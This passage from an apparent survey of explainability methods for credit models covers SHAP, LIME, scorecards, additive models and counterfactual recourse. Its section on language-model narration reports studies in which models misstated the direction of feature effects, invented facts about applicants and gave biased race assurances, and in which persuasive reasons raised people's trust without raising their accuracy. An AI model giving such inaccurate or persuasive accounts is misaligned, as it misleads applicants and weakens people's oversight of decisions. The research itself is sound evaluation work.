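| Overdue accounts | 0 | 0% |

The lender would give a short credit history as the main reason and the number of inquiries as the second.

The table has five groups instead of ten inputs because several inputs measure nearly the same thing. For another refused applicant, the two highest individual scores were for the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount past due, which both concern overdue debt. A list of the top two inputs would have repeated one reason and omitted the applicant's short credit history, which came second after grouping. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that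 a group's score generally differs from the sum of its members' scores, so the firm has to switch the whole group at once. The firm must also decide which reason to name within a group, because a bad score for revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

The choice of reference can change the main reason for a refusal. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who also has one missed payment but spends 20% of income on debt, and who just passes at 0.80. The missed payment now scores zero because both people have one, and the debt accounts for the whole fall of 0.14. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in simulated credit bureau records. When they compared one refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the largest factor was a recent serious delinquency. When they compared the same applicant,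 using the same model, with narrowly passing applicants who had more similar payment histories, the largest factor was revolving credit. US credit rules accept more than one comparison group, so a lender has some freedom to choose the reasons it gives.

Nair and colleagues add that the model itself has to behave sensibly. If more overdue accounts sometimes lowered the predicted risk, no method of dividing the prediction among features could produce reasons that a customer would accept. They also object to predictions that jump at a threshold, because two applicants on either side of it can get different decisions however similar they are. Tree models, whose feature scores are the quickest to compute exactly, make such jumps, although the jumps may be small when many trees are combined.

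### Inspecting the whole model

A validator can compute feature scores for thousands of past cases and look for patterns. The average size of an input's scores shows how much it matters overall, and a plot with one point per person shows how its effect varies between people. In mortality data on 14,407 people, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found risk factors that mattered a great deal for a few people, which an average would hide. They also tracked scores over time to find which inputs were making a hospital's model less accurate.

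Such a plot can also reveal interactions that a single explanation does not show. In the loan example, a debt level of 45% scores −0.04 relative to the reference applicant for people without a missed payment and −0.09 for people with one. A validator who saw two scores for the same debt level would know to look for a second input that explained the difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues developed a way to choose a varied set of cases for people who have time to read only a few. In their best-known example, a text classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Readers could not have learned from the accuracy figure that the classifier would fail on messages from elsewhere.

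### Having a language model put the scores into words

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money. Analysts using the system found SHAP charts slow to interpret. The developers then had a language model write summaries, which used phrases like "a sudden spike in inflows" instead of a variable name and a number. The analysts reported that they could form a first hypothesis faster with the summaries.

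In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction and a table of inputs with their scores. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, based on the largest scores. In a credit scoring test with 68 people, 84% chose the right one-sentence summary of a decision after reading a story, compared with 34% after seeing a SHAP chart. When they had to predict the effect of changing two inputs, 65% were right with stories and 49% with charts. When they had to pick the statement that matched the explanation, the difference was not statistically significant.

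The request for a plausible story carries a risk. In a sample that Martens and colleagues published, GPT-4 wrote that a refused applicant lived in their own house, although the data showed that the applicant rented. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such errors occur. They had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about 100 people from each of four datasets, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. The results for a German credit dataset were:

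| Language model | Input values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

In 86% of the errors in direction across all four datasets, the explanation gave something that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, the credit model counted having no checking account in applicants' favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. An applicant who believed one could spend months trying to fix something that had not counted against them.

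These errors affected some groups more than others. In an employment dataset, the prediction model treated one to five years of experience as favourable, and GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so women received more false explanations. Withholding gender from the language model would not have solved this, because the experience figure triggered the error. The two most accurate language models showed no such gaps in faithfulness, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew applicants' race, it assured rejected non-white law school applicants more often than white ones that race had played no role. These assurances left less room for the explanation within the 250-word limit.

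A firm can check the text automatically before anyone receives it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) have a second language model extract each input's value, direction and rank from the text and compare them with the SHAP table. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires that the contributions in the text add up to the prediction and that every number be traceable to the scores. Both checks would catch text that misreports the scores, but not scores that misdescribe the model.

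Readers' reactions are a poor substitute for these checks. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 people in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote text to accompany SHAP, LIME and other charts. With the text, participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher, but the experiment did not test what they had understood. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance, with 320 people who saw GPT-4o's predictions with or without its written reasons. The reasons made people follow the predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, so the result may not carry over to text that reports feature scores.

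### The case for scoring

The strongest practical argument for feature scores is that they do not tie the lender to one kind of model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that could compare different models and work on ones not yet invented. A lender can replace a neural network with boosted trees and keep the same procedure for explaining refusals. The scores also give reasons specific to each applicant, whereas a general list of the model's inputs would be the same for everyone.

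Lundberg, Erion and colleagues also argue that a simpler model can be more misleading than a complex one. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant inputs, and boosted trees identified the relevant ones more accurately. This is a weakness of linear models in particular, since other readable models can represent curves.

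An auditor can also repeat the calculation years later and confirm that the scores add up, if the lender stores the inputs, the reference, the model version and the scores. But Sudjianto and Burakov caution that a correct total does not show that the lender chose an appropriate reference, and different scoring methods can rank the same inputs differently. Wilson suggests that lenders use SHAP and LIME to justify approvals and denials, but a score of −0.13 for a missed payment shows only that the entry lowered the prediction, not that the entry was correct.

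## Using models that people can read directly

Lenders need feature scores only because they use models that people cannot read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not use such models when the stakes are high. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, the lender could use it to make the decisions instead. An imperfect imitation misdescribes the model for some applicants (one in ten if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and they cannot tell that their explanations are wrong.

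The argument works well against methods that imitate a model, such as LIME, but less well against narrower statements about the model. For example, "Without the missed payment, the prediction would have been 0.84" is exactly true of the loan model, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be true even though it is always incomplete.

Rudin also warns that an imitation can reproduce a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score that used them in a non-linear way could produce the same pattern without using race.

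Complicated models also make mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A judge who cannot see the formula may not realise that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge.

### Scorecards

Lenders used readable models long before machine learning. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, trace statistical credit scoring back to 1941 and say that logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s. A scorecard turns such a regression into points that anyone can add up. In the loan example, the lender could start every applicant at 600 points, subtract 20 for high debt and 30 for a missed payment, and approve anyone with at least 560:

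| Income spent on debt | Missed payments | Points | Scorecard's decision | Complex model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 600 | Approve | 0.88 |
| 45% | None | 600 − 20 = 580 | Approve | 0.84 |
| 20% | One | 600 − 30 = 570 | Approve | 0.80 |
| 45% | One | 600 − 20 − 30 = 550 | Refuse | 0.66 |

All four decisions match those of the complex model, and the points are the explanation. The refused applicant lost 50 points but needed to lose no more than 40 to be approved. If the missed payment is a recording error, the applicant can work out that the correct total is 580, which is enough for approval.

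The scorecard subtracts 20 points for high debt whether or not the applicant has missed a payment, so it loses information about how much riskier the combination is. That loss would matter if the lender also used the prediction to set the interest rate.

To build a real scorecard, an analyst divides each input into ranges and gives each range a value called the weight of evidence:

*weight of evidence* = ln (share of repaying borrowers in the range ÷ share of defaulters in the range)

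If 10% of repaying borrowers and 30% of defaulters had one missed payment, the value for that range would be ln(0.10 ÷ 0.30), or −1.10. A logistic regression then estimates a coefficient for each input, and the analyst converts the results into points. Rudin warns that rounding the coefficients tends to make the model less accurate. The RiskSLIM algorithm avoids this by searching directly for the best whole-number points, with a penalty for every input it uses.

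### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model also adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the general formula, which for *d* inputs is:

*g*(E[*Y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f_d*(*x_d*)

Here E[*Y*] is the expected outcome, such as the chance of repayment, and *β*₀ is a starting value. Each function *f* gives one input's contribution at each value of that input. The function *g* converts the prediction to a scale where the contributions add up, usually log odds when the prediction is a probability. If every *f* is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. If every *f* is a series of steps, it works like a scorecard.

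Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, written *f_jq*(*x_j*, *x_q*). Adding one for the extra drop when high debt and a missed payment occur together would be enough to reproduce the loan model exactly.

The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, learns these curves from data. It fits a small decision tree to one input, fits a tree for the next input to the remaining errors, and cycles through all the inputs up to thousands of times. It then combines the trees for each input into one curve, which a validator can inspect as a chart. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the inputs' contributions explain each prediction exactly, because the model adds them to make the prediction.

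### How much accuracy a lender gives up

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Credit researchers usually test such claims with the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaying borrower as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The loan scorecard has the same AUC as the complex model because the AUC depends only on the ranking, and both models rank the four kinds of applicant in the same order.

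On real data, models that people can read directly often differ in accuracy from more complex ones. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. In 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the regression would rank the defaulter as riskier in about 734 pairs and the network in about 792.

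How much a lender gains from such a gap depends on where it sets the approval threshold. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, simulated this for the non-profit FinRegLab using US credit bureau data, with support from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. The AUC of boosted trees was 0.018 higher than that of logistic regression, less than a third of Alcarva's gap. With a cut-off at a 3% risk of default, the trees raised the approval rate from 65.2% to 67.7%, or 250 more approvals per 10,000 applicants. They also approved at least 9% fewer defaulters. At the higher cut-offs that subprime lenders use, the gain in approvals shrank or became a loss, but the trees screened out even more defaulters.

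Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The most accurate was TabPFN-3, which its developers train in advance on many other tables, so that it can make predictions from a lender's records without further training. The table sets the best readable model in each study against a leading complex one:

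| Study | Data | Readable model's AUC | Complex model's AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarva | One digital lender | Logistic regression, 0.734 | Neural network, 0.792 | 0.058 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression, 0.719 | Boosted trees, 0.775 | 0.056 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Average of 14 datasets | Logistic regression, 0.715 | TabPFN-3, 0.764 | 0.050 |
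| Zhao and Cochran | US credit bureau | Logistic regression, 0.865 | Boosted trees, 0.883 | 0.018 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Lending Club loans | Explainable boosting machine, 0.674 | Boosted trees, 0.669 | −0.006 |

The gaps in AUC are safer to compare than the AUCs themselves. *AI‐Driven Credit‐Risk Stratification for Banking* (2026) cautions that published results on the Taiwanese and Lending Club data are largely not comparable, because researchers prepare the data differently.

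Logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the complex models in the first four studies, which counts against the broadest form of Rudin's claim. But those studies did not test a modern additive model. Schwartz and colleagues tested one on loans issued after those in the training data and found that it performed slightly better than boosted trees. They did not tune the models extensively, so the small difference is weak evidence that the additive model is better. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar near-tie across 40 datasets from various fields, with a mean AUC of 0.919 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.917 for the boosted-tree method LightGBM.

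*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many inputs acting together. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model scored 0.900 and a black box 0.917. A predictor built only from the black box's explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box, so the paper argues, against Rudin, that an organisation can keep the more accurate model and lose little by explaining it afterwards. However, that result is an average, and Rudin's objection concerns the individual people whose explanations are wrong.

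Rudin expects good readable models to exist for two reasons. Because data are finite, many models often fit them almost equally well, and a large set of such models probably includes a readable one. Readable models also help analysts improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. A benchmark on fixed data cannot measure that benefit. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues won a prize by entering an additive model instead, and Rudin reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

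Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends that analysts start with a simple model, move to an additive one and then to a complex one, and measure the gain. This comparison would show a lender whether its own accuracy gap is closer to Alcarva's or to Schwartz and colleagues'.

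Kanziga and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by adding a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression. This closed the whole gap on the Taiwanese data. The model also outputs the share of each prediction that comes from the readable part, and a prediction counts as fully readable if that share is at least 90%. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese cases met this threshold.

They then applied the method to East African survey data to predict who had a bank account. The opaque part dominated more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with primary education or less, by 32 points. Part of this difference may come from the formula, which tends to give a low readable share when the regression's prediction is low. But a lender using such a model could give its clearest reasons to its better-educated customers.

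### Readable in name only

An additive model that uses all 87 inputs in the Lending Club data has 87 contributions to inspect, even without pair terms. That is too many to read by Rudin's own standard of about seven items, even though the model's form is readable. Shortening the model may reduce accuracy only slightly. Schwartz and colleagues found that using more than ten inputs brought no substantial improvement. The compact models in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* had 14 to 28 times fewer terms than the most accurate ones, and their AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 lower. However, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found that those that search for compact models took significantly longer to train.

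A long model can also produce short reasons for a decision. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any of many combinations is true, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". The lender needs to show the applicant only one combination that applies. In the loan example this would be "high debt and a missed payment", which describes the refusal better than two separate deductions do. But if several combinations apply, an applicant who fixes only the one on the notice will still be refused. A validator also has to read every combination in the model.

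Inputs can be unreadable too. When a dataset had more than 99 inputs (one had 2,986), Baesens and colleagues merged them into at most 99 "principal components", each a weighted mixture of the originals. A logistic regression on these components still has one coefficient for each, but a lender could not tell an applicant what "component 14" means or how to improve it. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data with naturally meaningful inputs, so it does not cover models like this.

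### Readable but unfair or wrong

Alcarva's logistic regression did not use sensitive attributes, yet it disadvantaged a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group. That group's rate of favourable decisions was 0.67 times the comparison group's, a figure known as the disparate-impact ratio. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) stresses that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because finding discrimination also requires a judgement about norms and context. But a lender would at least have to investigate a ratio that low. Reading the coefficients would not reveal it, because the ratio depends on how the inputs are distributed across the groups.

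The neural network's ratio was worse, at 0.58. A model trained with a technique to reduce such disparities achieved a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. Its results were more equal and more accurate than those of the logistic regression trained without the technique, so a lender concerned about fairness cannot simply pick the readable model.

A readable term can also be wrong or easy to misread. In the explainable boosting machine that Schwartz and colleagues trained, one pair term seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan size showed the opposite, as one would expect. The model may have picked up a quirk of the data. But a pair term only adjusts the two separate curves, so the total could still be sensible, and a reader has to add all three to check.

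Rudin argues that people can detect and debate such problems more easily when they can see the model. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. A defence lawyer could object to that rule, but only if the court disclosed it. According to Rudin, COMPAS would probably be readable too if its owner did not keep the formula secret.

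## Telling people what would have changed the decision

A readable model can help applicants only if the lender discloses it, and many lenders would refuse. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain any model's decisions without disclosing the model. For example, an applicant who earned £30,000 might learn that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

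Wachter and colleagues wanted the applicant to understand why the lender refused, find grounds to contest the refusal, and learn what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. They wanted organisations to give counterfactuals on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including decisions outside the GDPR's rules on automation. The EU's Court of Justice has since remarked that telling people how variations in their data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation.

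The loan example has two valid counterfactuals: cutting debt to 20% of income, which gives a prediction of 0.80, and removing the missed payment, which gives 0.84. The first offers the applicant recourse, while the second is mainly useful for contesting a payment wrongly recorded as missed.

### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

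*minimise over x′, maximise over λ:* *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *x′* is an altered version, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for that version, and *y′* is the target output, such as 0.80. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The computer solves for *x′* repeatedly, raising *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. This resembles training a model, except that the computer holds the model fixed and adjusts the data.

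For the distance *d*, they suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by a measure of how much people vary on that input:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| ÷ MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value for input *k* and the median. A change to an input therefore counts for less if people differ widely on it. Adding absolute differences favours changing a few inputs, whereas adding squared differences tends to favour small changes to many.

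To show how much the choice matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would give each student an average prediction. For one white student, the answers were:

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student's actual data) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
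| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

No student could have a grade average of 8.4. The unadjusted measure produced this value because grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so a huge change in grades counted as a small one.

The loan example has a similar problem because most applicants have no missed payments, so the MAD for that input is zero and the formula cannot divide by it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of category as a distance of 1. If the MAD for debt is 10 percentage points, cutting debt by 25 points is a distance of 2.5, and removing the missed payment is the smaller change. If the MAD is 30 points, the distance is 0.83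 and cutting debt is the smaller change, even though the cut takes the applicant just as much effort.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that two lenders could advise the same person differently, because an extra year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's.

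### Several options, and limits on what people can do

Wachter and colleagues thought that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more useful than the nearest one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. In the loan example, either change is sufficient, so neither is necessary, but an applicant who hears about only one could easily think it is.

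The method that Mothilal and colleagues developed searches for *k* counterfactuals at once. It minimises:

(1/*k*) Σ *loss*(*f*(*cᵢ*), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ *dist*(*cᵢ*, *x*) − *λ*₂ × det(**K**)

The first two terms again penalise missing the desired outcome and moving far from the applicant's data. The third rewards variety among the counterfactuals, using the determinant of the matrix **K**. Each entry of **K** is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between two of the counterfactuals). With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − [1 ÷ (1 + distance)]², which is zero if they are identical. If the MAD for debt is 10 points, the two loan counterfactuals are 3.5 apart and the determinant is 0.95.

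Users can also rule out changes they cannot make by setting a range for an input or listing the inputs that may vary. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that a single unchangeable input can leave a person with no way to get a different decision, even if every other input can change. If the lender raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.81, an applicant with a correctly recorded missed payment could not qualify by cutting debt to 20%.

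Even when an applicant can change an input, doing so may change other inputs too. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval. The applicant finds a better-paid job, which resets the length of employment, another input to the model, and the lender refuses again. The explanation didn't mention length of employment, so the applicant had no reason to expect that changing jobs would count against them. An applicant who waited for a raise in the old job might have needed a smaller increase than the explanation stated, because their length of employment would have kept growing.

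The lender also chooses which outcome to explain. The counterfactual for a high-interest loan may differ from the one for a cheaper loan, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose whichever makes it more money. To give better advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would mean collecting even more personal data.

Recourse may also be harder for some groups than for others. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tested three types of model and three ways of generating counterfactuals on five datasets, and found that making predictions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), methods for training credit models to require similar effort from different groups, while accounting for risk and profit, are underdeveloped.

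### Whether following the advice will work

To recommend an action, a lender needs to know what else the action would change. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a hypothetical lender that approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If nothing else changed, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any raise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). A counterfactual explanation that treats the balance as fixed would therefore give the necessary raise as $25,000 instead of $10,000.

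Advice can also understate the change an applicant needs to make. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and the applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. A raise of 0.5 is enough only if spending stays the same. If spending rises by *α* for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5 ÷ (1 − *α*), which is 1 unit when *α* is 0.5. If *α* is 1 or more, no raise is enough. Plečko and colleagues add that even correct advice may fail, because circumstances the model cannot observe may differ when the applicant reapplies.

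A further question is whether the action makes the applicant more likely to repay. Suppose the refused applicant pays off debt by borrowing from a relative, and the new debt does not appear in the credit file. The model now predicts 0.80, but the applicant owes as much as before. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separate acceptance, which changes the prediction, from improvement, which changes what the model is trying to predict. The two goals lead to different optimisation problems:

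- **Causal recourse:** find the cheapest action *a* for which P(*the model approves* | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*.
- **Improvement-focused recourse:** find the cheapest action *a* for which P(*the person will repay* | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*.

Here do(*a*) means that the person carries out the action, and *t* is the required chance of success. Both calculations require causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

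Lenders retrain their models, so advice that improves an applicant's prediction without making them more likely to repay may stop working before they reapply. People following the advice can itself cause it to stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that screens software engineers. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active on the code-sharing site GitHub, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Once many people do so, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it.

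König and colleagues ran a simulation based on college admission data. After the model was retrained, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, but did not change among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause, so the simulation shows how badly ordinary counterfactual advice can fail, but not how often it does.

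They also construct a case in which genuine improvement fails. A model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people all have relatively little autonomy, a quality the data doesn't record. When they earn degrees, the average autonomy of degree holders falls. If these new degree holders make up just 20% of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

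Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could assess a returning applicant with the old model, or promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant makes the stated change within a set period. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup object that such a promise commits the lender to misclassifying people when the change doesn't make them more likely to repay. A time-limited promise seems more reasonable when the change makes repayment more likely, because an accurate new model would usually approve those applicants anyway.

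### Using counterfactuals to contest a decision

Treating the inputs as independent leads to poor advice about recourse, but it suits a search for errors. If a clerk records a missed payment by mistake, the applicant's income does not change. Wachter and colleagues defend their simple approach partly by arguing that people can use a counterfactual to decide which entries in a large file to check first.

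*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how far such explanations help people contest decisions. It defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and trusts the lender's advice, whereas someone contesting it suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer to hide. The paper considers three ways a decision can go wrong.

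**Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was rejected after taking personality tests. A counterfactual showing that a better test score would have led to an interview would support a discrimination claim. Behm would still have to show that his illness explained the score and was not relevant enough to the work to justify rejecting him. A counterfactual showing that the decision depended on race might be enough by itself. However, being a white man might change the decision even if being white or being a man alone would not. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

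In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not predict this if Yaojun ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Yaojun can see the pattern from the counterfactual, but needs medical knowledge to see why it does not apply.

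A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the decision, can help people find errors in the data or calculation. For example, a bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank states the ratio that would have led to approval, Aisha can see that her true ratio is already low enough. If the counterfactual is about something else, she won't see the error. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to show applicants their records and ask them to confirm the details.

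In all three cases, many counterfactuals are true at once, and the most useful one may not be the nearest. A lender could truthfully tell the refused loan applicant only about the debt, and a wrongly recorded missed payment would go undiscovered. A related danger appears in Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment, where the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students, although the same model produced both sets. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

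### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose for themselves which changes to test, using a limited number of queries to the model. A case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would help them decide what to ask. In Behm's case, the case worker might have suggested a query about the personality test. Queries would be limited because outsiders could use many answers to reconstruct the model or infer personal data about others.

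The proposal would mainly help stop lenders from choosing only convenient counterfactuals. It could also expose data errors more reliably than Huang and Grote's discussion of Aisha suggests. An applicant who has never missed a payment could enter 45% debt and no missed payments, and the loan model would approve. Since the lender refused the actual application, its file must contain something different, assuming the model has not changed. But showing the applicant the file would be cheaper and could reveal errors that the applicant did not suspect.

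Queries would help less with discrimination, because a person can vary only the inputs that the model uses. If a model leaves out race but uses postcodes closely correlated with it, changing race in a query will not change the result. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias. In a case like Yaojun's, the query shows only what the model does, so the case worker would have to explain why the prediction is wrong.

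Any limit on queries must also balance giving people enough information against revealing the whole model. With thirty yes-or-no inputs, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, so ten queries spent on single changes would cover a third of them and leave none for pairs. For the two-input loan model, three queries would reveal every decision the lender could make. People who learn how a model works may game it, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already privileged are better placed to do so. Huang and Grote did not test the scheme with affected people, and they leave open how much it should be allowed to cost.

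## Giving reasons and evidence to contest a decision

Someone who queries a lender's model still has to argue that its result is wrong. Some legal scholars and philosophers think that this argument matters most, and that explaining the model is the wrong remedy or only part of the right one. Edwards and Veale (2017) argued early on, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk cites their warning that the output of explanation methods is likely to mean nothing to most people.

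### A justification instead of an account of the model

A lender can formally meet a duty to explain while telling the applicant nothing usable, which Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls a "regulatory fiction". This can happen when the lender discloses very little, such as only that it used AI, or when it discloses a great deal. Górski argues that even the source code, weights and training data would not be enough, because somebody would still have to connect them to the applicant's case. Part of the evidence comes from research in which lawyers saw texts with highlights on the passages that mattered most to a classifier. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the highlights.

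Górski's alternative is based on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is the process by which somebody arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and legal sources, and nobody expects it to include a record of the judge's brain activity. Górski thinks that explanation methods often provide something like that record, whereas a rejected loan applicant needs the lender's reasons for refusing.

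The comparison with courts also applies to a bank that relies on a credit bureau's score. In practice, Polish judges rarely depart from the opinions of expert witnesses, but they cannot justify a ruling merely by stating that an expert decided the matter. By analogy, the bank would still have to give the applicant its own reasons.

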